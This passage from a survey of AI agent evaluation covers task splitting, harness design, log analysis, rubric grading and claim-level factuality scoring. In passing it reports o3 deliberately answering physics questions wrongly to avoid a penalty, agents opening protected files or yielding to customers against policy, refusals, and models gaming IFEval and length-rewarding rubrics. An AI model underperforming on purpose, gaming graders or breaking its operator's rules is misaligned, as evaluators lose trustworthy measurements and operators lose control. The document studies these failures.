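Some of this gain may come from the scoring, which counts correct answers in the story but doesn't measure the story's quality. When Liu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade ordinary writing tasks out of ten, the parallel plan scored 8.53 and the best single-call method 8.47, which is practically a tie.

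Choosing each step after seeing the result of the previous one scored highest on Python functions (89.9) but lowest on the questions that combine several facts (53.3). Because no method was best on every task, Liu and colleagues built a system that chooses between them. A model picks a method based on the type and complexity of the task. The system runs that method, and a checking step estimates how confident it can be in the answer. If confidence is low, the system tries a more elaborate method. In their tests, no fixed method was both cheaper and more accurate than this system. However, the system will accept a wrong answer if the checking step gives it high confidence.

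*ACONIC* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues) expresses a task as a set of constraints and uses a formal measure of the task's complexity to decide how to divide it. It reports gains of 10 to 40 percentage points on SATBench, a set of logic puzzles, and Spider, a set of database questions.

Treewidth, a well-known measure of how tangled a set of constraints is, is low when a problem falls into small groups of variables that overlap only a little. Suppose someone has to schedule ten meetings, and each meeting can clash only with the one before and the one after. The treewidth is 1, and someone scheduling the meetings in order needs to know only the time of the previous one. If any two of the ten can clash, the treewidth is 9, and whoever schedules the last meeting needs to know all nine earlier times. Splitting the second problem saves little, because each part needs almost all the information in the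 whole problem.

The database questions in Laban and colleagues' experiment also came from Spider, and GPT-4.1's score on them fell from 93.0 to 46.0 when it got the request in pieces. In the ACONIC study, splitting raised scores. The models and prompts were different, but the more important difference is probably that ACONIC has all the constraints before it splits the task, while the model in the conversations had to start before it knew what the later pieces were. ACONIC also needs a task that someone can write down as constraints, so it suits logic puzzles and database queries much better than a request for a readable report.

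### Instructions with a part missing

When one agent hands a step to another, it can leave out something the second agent needs, and so can a user who stops explaining too soon. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such omissions. They adapted 48 office and programming tasks, and wrote a full version of each and six versions in which the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing.

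Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times. The grader checked separately whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it kept to the original constraints:

| Version | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not listed |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
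| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents without a clear goal or context mostly failed to finish, but they rarely broke a rule. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished about as often as before but broke the rules much more often. A benchmark that checked only the finished work would have detected almost nothing wrong in the runs with unclear constraints.

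The zero in the last row shows what agents do when nobody tells them about a rule. It is weak evidence of how careful they are, especially since they kept to the constraints 98.7% of the time when the instructions were complete. In one task, the agent has to find times for a meeting. The full version forbids it to open certain protected files, while the version with the constraint missing tells it to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The grader still applies the ban, so an agent that follows its instructions fails. The SWE-bench tasks whose tests enforce unstated requirements have the same fault of task validity.

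With an ambiguous constraint, the meeting task still tells the agent not to retrieve clearly secret material, but the tools' descriptions present the protected files as part of the submission process. A cautious assistant would ask before opening them. Agents asked in only 5.8% of all runs with an ambiguous constraint, and broke the rules in more than half.

Some of the goal versions are also close to unanswerable. One full task is to report the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version requests "a suitable summary" of the file, and an agent that writes a good paragraph about its contents fails because the grader accepts only a number. The missing version just names the file. The agent's best option there is to ask, but agents did so in less than a third of the runs with a missing goal. They didn't always guess in the others. In 141 missing-goal runs with the model GLM-5.3 in the harness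 Codex, the agent left the task unfinished without breaking a rule 112 times, and had asked a question in only 55 of those.

Asking questions didn't raise an agent's score, because nobody replied. Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped by giving each run that asked a question the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. With the goal missing, the share of runs that finished the task within the rules would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. With a constraint missing, it would rise from zero to 3.2%. An agent can easily notice that it has no goal, but nothing shows it that a constraint is missing, so the person or program that hands over the task has to remember to include the constraints.

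### When splitting helps

Suppose a model gets a whole job right 80% of the time, and gets each step right 97% of the time when the job is split into four. If every step receives all the information it needs, the split job succeeds about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). But if each of the three handovers between steps loses something important 5% of the time, the success rate falls to about 76% (0.97⁴ × 0.95³), which is worse than not splitting the job. Splitting improves the result only if each handover works more than about 97% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them later.

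Splitting therefore helps when the parts are much easier than the whole and little information has to pass between them, as in translation. Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and the translations scored no worse than when the models got the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely changes the right translation of an earlier one, whereas the last fact in the snowball problem changes the entire answer.

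Independent parts of a task can still need some of the same information. Suppose a library wants to send overdue notices to 200 borrowers. In one long request, the model might skip a few people or mix up two of them. If the library instead made 200 short requests, each with one borrower's name, book and due date, a mistake would affect only one notice, and staff could check each notice against one record. But if the library has cancelled all fines for August and whoever splits the job leaves this out of the short requests, all 200 notices will include a fine that nobody owes. Checking them against the borrowers' records won't reveal the error.

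## The same model with different tools and instructions

A model receives instructions and tools from its harness as well as the user's request, and the harness's designers decide how much of each tool's output the model sees. These choices can let a model succeed at a task it would otherwise fail, much as models that couldn't list the moves for the Tower of Hanoi could still write a program to print them.

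### Commands designed for a model

Many early coding agents worked through a plain command line designed for people. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo simpler commands. They reasoned that a person can skip irrelevant text on a screen, while a model has to process all of it and may do worse as a result.

The harness's file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. To change a file, the model gives a range of lines and the new text. The harness checks the edit for syntax errors before saving it. If it finds one, it discards the edit and returns a short error message with the affected code so that the model can try again. Searches list at most 50 matches. The harness also shortens all but the last five results in the history to one line each.

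Yang and colleagues tested this design on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug fixes, and then changed one feature at a time:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full design | 18.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No syntax check before saving | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
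| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3% |
| Plain command line, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Plain command line, without one | 7.3% |

Removing the edit command hurt performance most. The model then had to rewrite whole files or use a command-line tool that was awkward for multi-line changes, and neither method showed the result. The syntax check helped because one bad edit often led to another. Edits had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed attempt.

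Extra features could also lower performance. When the search tool showed one match at a time, as many text editors do, the model tended to go through every match and use up its budget. It solved fewer tasks than it did with no search tool.

The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points comes from comparing the full design with a plain command line that lacks the worked example. The gain is 7.0 points when both have the example and 9.0 when neither does. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be luck, since three points is only nine tasks.

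### Interfaces for newer models

Specialised interfaces still had an advantage a year later. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent beat a general-purpose harness in 11 of 12 comparisons with the model held fixed. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, a specialised harness won 9 of 12. Most set-ups ran only once, so the consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the gap in any single comparison.

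The best harness also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

Special commands no longer seem to give the strongest coding models of 2026 much advantage. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, with mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result. A loss proportional to GPT-4 Turbo's would have been about 15 tasks.

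Their study covers seven models and, unlike most comparisons, reruns the same set-up unchanged as a control. On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes, the same as switching harnesses, while switching models changed 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 other tasks, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other on the first run. On the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

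Some models still depend heavily on the harness. Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of the 445 tasks with OpenCode and 78 to 79% with the other two harnesses. One likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Hitting the limit ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. But OpenCode was the best harness for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

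Dan and colleagues also found, on their revised SWE-bench Pro, that the choice of harness affected some models' scores much more than others'. The gap between the best and worst of three harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compared ten models in seven harnesses, only partly supports the idea that better models are less sensitive to the harness. Stronger models varied less between harnesses in how often they earned at least 80% of a task's credit, but not in how often they earned all of it.

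These gaps are all much smaller than the roughly 28 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between two harnesses for Devstral-2. Training may explain part of that larger gap. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. A harness can also look weak because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. In another study Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

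A harness can make a model more expensive to run with little effect on its score. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run with Claude Code as with OpenCode, with no detectable gain in score. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

### Reading the transcripts

A low score doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability or failed for another reason. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should study the logs, which record what an agent received, did and submitted. In some evaluations the paper reviews, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raised scores by over 10%.

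Logs can also reveal conflicting instructions. In AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research, agents are supposed to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer anyway and set a separate marker to "false". Some models therefore submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

Other models refuse a task, either openly or by stopping work, and the grader counts both as failures. In a rarer case, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. From the score alone, a reader might conclude that it couldn't answer them correctly.

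An error in the log of a failed run may not have caused the failure. Kapoor and colleagues found that a crashed browser, missing file or similar obstacle appeared in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. On two of these benchmarks, however, even successful runs almost always included at least one failed tool call. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the same errors occur in successful runs. If obstacles also appeared in 38% of successful runs, for example, removing them would probably help little. A better test would be to remove the obstacle and restart the agent from just before the error, but Kapoor and colleagues couldn't afford to do this.

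Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to the airline tasks in *τ-bench*. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse. Language models then judged, without knowing the official result, whether each answer deserved to pass, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

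Without these faulty tasks, 13 models passed an average of 40.0% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 20.8%. The models must therefore have passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. Kirgis and colleagues call the original result under-elicited, meaning that the evaluation failed to bring out what the models could do. The term is slightly misleading here, because most of the faults were in the tasks or the grading, and a better harness wouldn't have fixed them.

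Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs also showed that customers who pushed for an exception persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often.

### Twelve measures of reliability

A company that deploys an agent can't keep its tools and users' wording as fixed as a benchmark does. Rabanser and colleagues split each of their four dimensions of reliability into separate measures, twelve in all:

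| Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How well the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and rephrased requests |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than failures, and a score that combines both |
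| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, attempted 26 sound airline tasks from *τ-bench* and 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches and work with files. Accuracy rose steadily on both. Overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA. The average leaves out safety because good results on the other dimensions could hide a rare disaster. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but their outcomes were hardly more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

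To measure sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. The measure is:

prompt robustness = accuracy on rephrased requests / accuracy on original requests, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that solves 80% of the original requests and 68% of the rephrased ones scores 0.85. One that drops from 40% to 28% scores 0.70, although both lost 12 points. The score is capped at 1, so an agent that isn't sensitive to wording will still average slightly below 1, because unlucky results on the rephrased requests lower its score and lucky ones can't raise it above 1. The measure also misses changes that cancel out, such as when rephrasing makes an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed.

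It also assumes that rephrasing leaves the task unchanged. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rephrased version asks for the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps. In another example, from a stronger setting that the main results don't use, "3 checked bags" became three bags "with me". That could mean hand luggage, so an agent that fails the rephrased version may still have understood it.

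Models differed widely in their sensitivity to rephrasing. Nearly all seemed to cope well with faulty tools, but that test was mild. The harness introduced a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call itself up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the harness recovers from most faults itself and the agent receives an error on about 2% of calls.

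Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, and acknowledge that others might give different results. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested three models on 36 AI research tasks, changing the harness raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's average score by up to 0.055, while it changed no model's best score in three attempts by more than 0.035. The difference is small, but it suggests that the harness affected how consistently the models performed more than what they could achieve.

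### One interface for every model, or the best for each

An evaluator can test every model in the same harness or look for the best harness for each. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. It argues that people interpret such scores in incompatible ways, as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress, or a guide to what an agent will do once deployed.

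Suppose two models have these scores:

| Model | Shared harness | Best known harness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62% |
| B | 50% | 66% |

A company should choose A if its systems are built around the shared harness, and B if it is free to adopt any harness. If the benchmark measures the ability to break into computer networks, a regulator also needs to know B's 66% result, because an attacker can use whichever harness works best.

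A shared harness measures how well models work under the same conditions, but the result isn't necessarily the limit of a model's ability, since one setting can hold a model back. When Liu and Han raised the limit on reply length for Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, its passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though this could still be chance. A very simple harness also affects the result. mini-SWE-agent never shortens the history of a long job, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at the hard tasks ended because the history was longer than the model could read. The model also failed most of those tasks in the other harnesses.

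A model's score with the best known harness is a better estimate of what the model can do, but it can be too high. If seven harnesses are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the seven scores will be about two points too high on average. *Harness-Bench* avoids this by choosing a harness for each model on some tasks and measuring the gain on others.

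Testing on separate tasks doesn't help if a harness contains the answers. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on evaluations with the official few-shot agent for *τ-bench*, which gives the model worked examples, before they discovered that some of the examples came from the test. An evaluator who picked the highest score could easily have chosen that agent. Unequal effort is another problem, because a company may spend months improving a harness for its own model while an outside evaluator spends a day on each rival. A low score with the best known harness may only mean that nobody has built a good one for that model.

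The choice of harness matters most when models have similar scores. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code ranked in the same order in all three harness settings. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the order of three models changed with the harness, but the test had only 15 tasks, and the largest change in any model's score was four tasks.

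Many leaderboards mix the two approaches. In Dan and colleagues' main results, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2% with Claude Code and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2% with mini-SWE-agent. They present these as results for whole systems, which is correct because the six-point gap is smaller than the difference that changing the harness made to Inkling's score. To measure how much of the gap is due to the models, an evaluator would have to run both models in both harnesses and repeat at least one of the four set-ups unchanged.

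## Grading long work against many small criteria

A set of tests or a maintainer gives a patch one verdict. One verdict is less useful for a whole research project or a page of medical advice, where two failed attempts can differ greatly. Evaluators therefore often grade such work with a rubric, a list of separate criteria that may carry different weights. The system still does the whole job when the grading is split this way.

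### A research paper in hundreds of parts

In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked AI agents to replicate the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers. An agent received the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but had to write all the code itself and submit a script that runs the experiments. The evaluators ran this script on a fresh computer to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

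Each paper has its own rubric, which Starace and colleagues wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree. The top item is that the agent has replicated the paper, the next level lists the main contributions, and these divide into smaller items until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these small items, each graded pass or fail. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and this calculation repeats up to the top.

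Suppose a small grading tree has a methods branch with weight 3 and a results branch with weight 1, and the methods branch has three equally weighted items. An agent that meets two of the methods items and none of the results items scores 2/3 on methods and 0 on results, so its overall score is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 50%.

The items are of three kinds. These are the scores of OpenAI's o1 on all 20 papers, and of people with doctoral training in machine learning on three of them (the best of three attempts, after 48 hours of work):

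| Kind of item | Number of items | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code looks correct | 3,674 | 43.3% | 72.4% |
| The experiment ran | 4,076 | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| The result matches the paper | 566 | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Whole rubric | 8,316 | 24.4% | 41.4% |

o1 scored 24.4% without matching any results. Nearly all of its points came from code, which must therefore carry roughly half of the weight. An agent could score about 50% with code that looks right but never runs. Starace and colleagues accept that matching the results is what replication means, and included the other items so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve.

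These scores are out of date, since the models are from 2024 and early 2025. They also depended on the harness. In the main set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. With a second harness that prevented the agents from finishing early and prompted them to work step by step, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude scored 16.1%.

An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model did most of the grading. For each criterion, the model received the paper and the most relevant files. To test this method, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the model's verdicts with their own. They used F1, a measure that is 1 for a perfect judge and falls with both false passes and false fails. Random marking scored 0.49. o3-mini scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per paper, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert.

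The judge was best at deciding whether results matched (0.94) and worst at deciding whether code was correct (0.72). The low score on code is unfortunate because code items carry much of the weight.

### What a partial score is good for

Partial credit is easier to examine on a smaller task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) divides each of 396 tasks into three to six weighted subtasks. One task is to repair a program that queries a database too often. For example, a library's program with this fault might fetch a list of 200 loans and then send a separate query for each borrower's name, making 201 queries where one or two would do.

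| Subtask | Weight |
|---|---|
| Find the cause | 0.25 |
| Make a repair that reduces the number of queries | 0.35 |
| Keep the data intact | 0.20 |
| Pass the supplied tests | 0.20 |

An agent that does everything except pass the tests scores 0.80 when each part is graded separately and 0 when the work is graded as a whole. The 0 is more useful to someone who wants to install the repair without reading it, since a program that fails its tests may not work at all. The 0.80 is more useful to a programmer who will finish the job, or to a researcher comparing models that rarely complete a task.

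But an agent that passes the tests and damages the data also scores 0.80, and its mistake could be much more harmful. So anyone using the partial score needs the four separate marks too.

Partial credit can even reward doing very little. An agent that finds the cause but doesn't change the program keeps the data intact. If the tests check only the program's output, it passes those too and scores 0.65. An agent that finds the cause and makes the repair, but damages the data and fails the tests, scores 0.60. If 0.05 were moved to the repair from each of the data and test subtasks, the first agent would score 0.55 and the second 0.70.

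Changing the weights can't reverse the ranking of two agents if one completes everything the other does and more. In other cases, which agent ranks higher may depend on the weights, and often no choice of weights is obviously correct. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on their tasks, with these average results:

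| Time a person needs | Partial credit | Full success | Credit in a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 81% | 76% | 21% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 66% | 60% | 15% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61% | 51% | 20% |
| Over 2 hours | 59% | 53% | 13% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it because a successful run always earns full credit. Failed runs earned so little on average that at most about a quarter of them can have reached 0.80. The gap between the two scores was six points on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, ten on tasks of up to two hours, and six on the longest tasks. This only partly supports the claim by Khanal and colleagues that the gap widens on long tasks.

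### Better logic and a lower total

Weighting all criteria equally is also a choice. In Zhou and Shbita's diagram experiment, models drew sequence diagrams, which show who sends what to whom and in what order. Two judge models scored each diagram on several criteria, including syntax, logic, completeness and error handling, and the combined score gave every criterion the same weight. Better prompts raised a model's logic score but lowered its overall score.

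This happened with two models. The logic score rose by almost 13 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 15 for Granite 3.3 8B. With equal weights, the other criteria must have lost more than that combined. Zhou and Shbita suggest that the diagrams may have become less complete.

A developer who saw only the combined score would probably have dropped the new prompt, while one who saw only the logic score would have missed the damage. The new prompt may still be worth using if a person will fill in the missing steps, but it's a bad choice if the diagram goes straight into a manual.

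Some criteria also don't need a judge's opinion. One faulty diagram names the mobile app from the description "App" but then sends a message to "Application". Zhou and Shbita recommend checking syntax with a program, which gives the same result every time, and using model judges only for criteria such as logic.

### Rubrics written by doctors

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade medical advice. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 different criteria written by 262 doctors from 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. A model grades each answer against the criteria, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum possible.

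To check this grading, OpenAI had doctors judge answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the 60,896 verdicts. It reports that GPT-4.1, the grader, had an F1 of 0.709 against the doctors, with passes and fails weighted equally. Doctors compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation, so the model was about as good as a second doctor.

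That is a fairly low standard. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had just two graders. They passed 77% of the items, and two people who passed 77% of items at random would disagree 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The doctors' disagreement rate was therefore only a little over a third lower than the rate expected by chance.

Differences in strictness between doctors explained just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing information mattered more. In a subset of cases that other doctors had classified, graders disagreed this often:

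| Type of conversation | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only the medical evidence is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Context is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Doctors can apparently agree on how an answer should deal with uncertain evidence. But when a conversation leaves out important facts about the patient, each grader may fill the gap differently. These two kinds of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would probably remain even if the conversations were clearer. Some doctors may also grade the same case differently a second time, but the data can't be used to check this because no doctor graded the same case twice.

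### Do rubrics make judging more reliable?

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that criteria written by physicians are "a very good way to do such evaluations". One argument for such criteria is that graders should disagree less about a small, specific question than about an overall judgement.

The HealthBench data give that argument little support. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, doctors' agreement on single yes-or-no items was about 0.37. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another medical evaluation, MedHELM, in which clinicians rated answers on a graded scale and their agreement was 0.43 on a similar measure. The comparison shows that a yes-or-no item can be as hard to agree on as a broader rating, but it doesn't show that broad ratings are better, because the answers, raters and questions were all different.

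Agreement between model judges and doctors also varies between rubrics. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical questions, a model judge reached an average F1 of 0.826 against two independent groups of doctors, compared with GPT-4.1's 0.709 on HealthBench.

A better argument for rubrics is that the total can be reliable even when single items aren't. Suppose two doctors disagree on 22% of items, and each is equally likely to be the stricter one on any item. On a rubric with ten equally weighted items, their totals will typically differ by about 15 points out of 100. With 100 items, the difference shrinks to about 5 points. As with voting in the Tower of Hanoi, this works only if errors are largely independent. If every grader overrates confident answers, adding items won't remove that bias.

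The fairest test is to have the same judge grade the same work with both a detailed rubric and a coarse one. Starace and colleagues tried something close to this with their model judge. They merged everything below the third level of the PaperBench rubric tree, and the judge gave each branch a single mark between 0 and 1. On the one submission they present, this cut the grading cost to a tenth and gave nearly the same total score as the full rubric. They saw unsatisfactory results in other cases but expect coarser rubrics to work better as judges improve, so a detailed rubric may partly make up for a weak judge.

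### Points for length

HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. In 2025, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. In February 2026, *Baichuan-M3* reported 65.1% for the model of that name and 63.3% for GPT-5.2.

A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, even if a patient would prefer a short one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore also gives scores adjusted for length. On HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and a shorter answer gains points at the same rate. These were the results in September 2026:

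| Model | Average length in characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-6 Astra is third by the original score and first by the adjusted one. The adjustment seems reasonable, but it makes the ranking depend on a rule about length that is separate from the doctors' criteria. *Baichuan-M3* doesn't mention any such adjustment to its figures, so they don't belong in the same ranking.

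OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where grading noise hides further progress. It recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark based on clinicians' own uses. On that benchmark, Astra has an adjusted score of 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 60.5.

### Meeting the criteria but missing the aim

Adding length is a mild way to gain points compared with skipping the task altogether. In IFEval, the benchmark where answering "AAA" every time earned points, one task is to write a story that uses the letter "i" no more than twice. The grader only counts that letter, so a single-character answer passes.

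Training can encourage this kind of result, because a model learns to do whatever earns points. Zhou and Shbita point out that developers have trained models on instructions with the same structure as IFEval's. They also cite a study in which rewording or reordering the instructions cut IFEval scores by up to 61.8%. Scores would drop like this if models had learned the test's format better than the general skill, but some of the new wordings may also have been harder to follow.

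Evaluators can hide the criteria from the model. PaperBench agents never see the rubric, and OpenAI's prompts don't mention the length penalty. Hiding the criteria protects a test better than it protects training, because a model rewarded with rubric scores can learn what earns points by trial and error, even if it never sees the rubric.

### Fatal errors and missing criteria

A rubric can also give a high score to a dangerous answer. Suppose someone describes heart attack symptoms, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 points for each of five lesser merits, such as plain language. An answer that has all five merits but never mentions an ambulance scores 25 out of 35, or 71%. An answer that says to call an ambulance and has one other merit scores 43%, though it is far more likely to save the person's life. Even if the first answer lost 10 points for advising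 the person to wait, it would still tie with the second.

Averaging over many conversations hides such errors further. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than their average, and that emergencies were among their weak points. HealthBench does have a separate set of consensus criteria for critical behaviour, including emergency referrals. Astra originally scored 95.4% on that set, and some of the points it lost may be grading errors.

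A simple remedy is to make some criteria compulsory, so that an answer fails if it misses any of them, and to use points only for the rest. In the heart attack example, the first answer would then score zero. Whole-task grading takes this to the extreme by making every criterion compulsory. Designers have to choose the compulsory criteria carefully, because wrongly failing a good answer on just one of them reduces its score to zero.

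Criteria may also depend on each other. In PaperBench, an experiment can't give the right result unless the code works. The tree lists earlier requirements first but doesn't specify which ones each item needs. ComplexBench, another benchmark that Zhou and Shbita discuss, records these dependencies. For a question about classic Chinese novels, it first checks whether the model recognised the subject, and marks the items on the analysis as dependent on that check.

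Weights can't account for a quality that the rubric leaves out. An agent in PaperBench could write unreadable code and lose no points unless a rubric item covers readability. A maintainer reading a whole patch can object to a fault that nobody thought to list. Evaluators can get some of this benefit by asking an expert to judge a sample of outputs as a whole before the expert sees the rubric scores. If the expert rejects an output that scored 90%, the reason may be a criterion that the rubric should include.

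## Checking a text claim by claim

Someone has to write a rubric before grading can start, but if the only question is whether a text is true, the items to check can come from the text itself. A language model splits the text into small claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. A search then finds evidence for or against each claim, and a checker, usually another model, decides whether the evidence supports it. The text's score is the share of its claims that are supported.

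### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of this method in *FActScore*. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and people corrected the split. Other people then compared each fact with Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

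Two people who checked the same facts agreed 88 to 96% of the time, depending on the system. Doctors agreed much less often on HealthBench, probably because Wikipedia has clear answers to most questions about where someone was born or what they won.

The checkers could also mark a fact as irrelevant, either because it had nothing to do with the person or because it depended on an earlier false statement. The published figures imply that irrelevant facts counted against a system. Leaving them out would change the scores considerably:

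| System | Published score | Score without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 85.4% |

PerplexityAI gains most because it searched the web and often copied results that were off the subject.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. They report that it comes within two percentage points of the human score, but this is true only if one picks the best variant for each system. The variant that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. As with a rubric, the total can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

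### Web search and a target number of facts

Wikipedia doesn't cover every subject. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues released in 2024, searches Google for evidence instead. It also rewrites vague claims and removes irrelevant ones. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5-turbo as its language model.

A system can get a perfect FActScore by writing one safe sentence. SAFE's authors therefore combined precision, the share of claims with support, with a measure of how much the text contains. If *S* of a text's *T* claims have support and a reader wants *K* facts, then:

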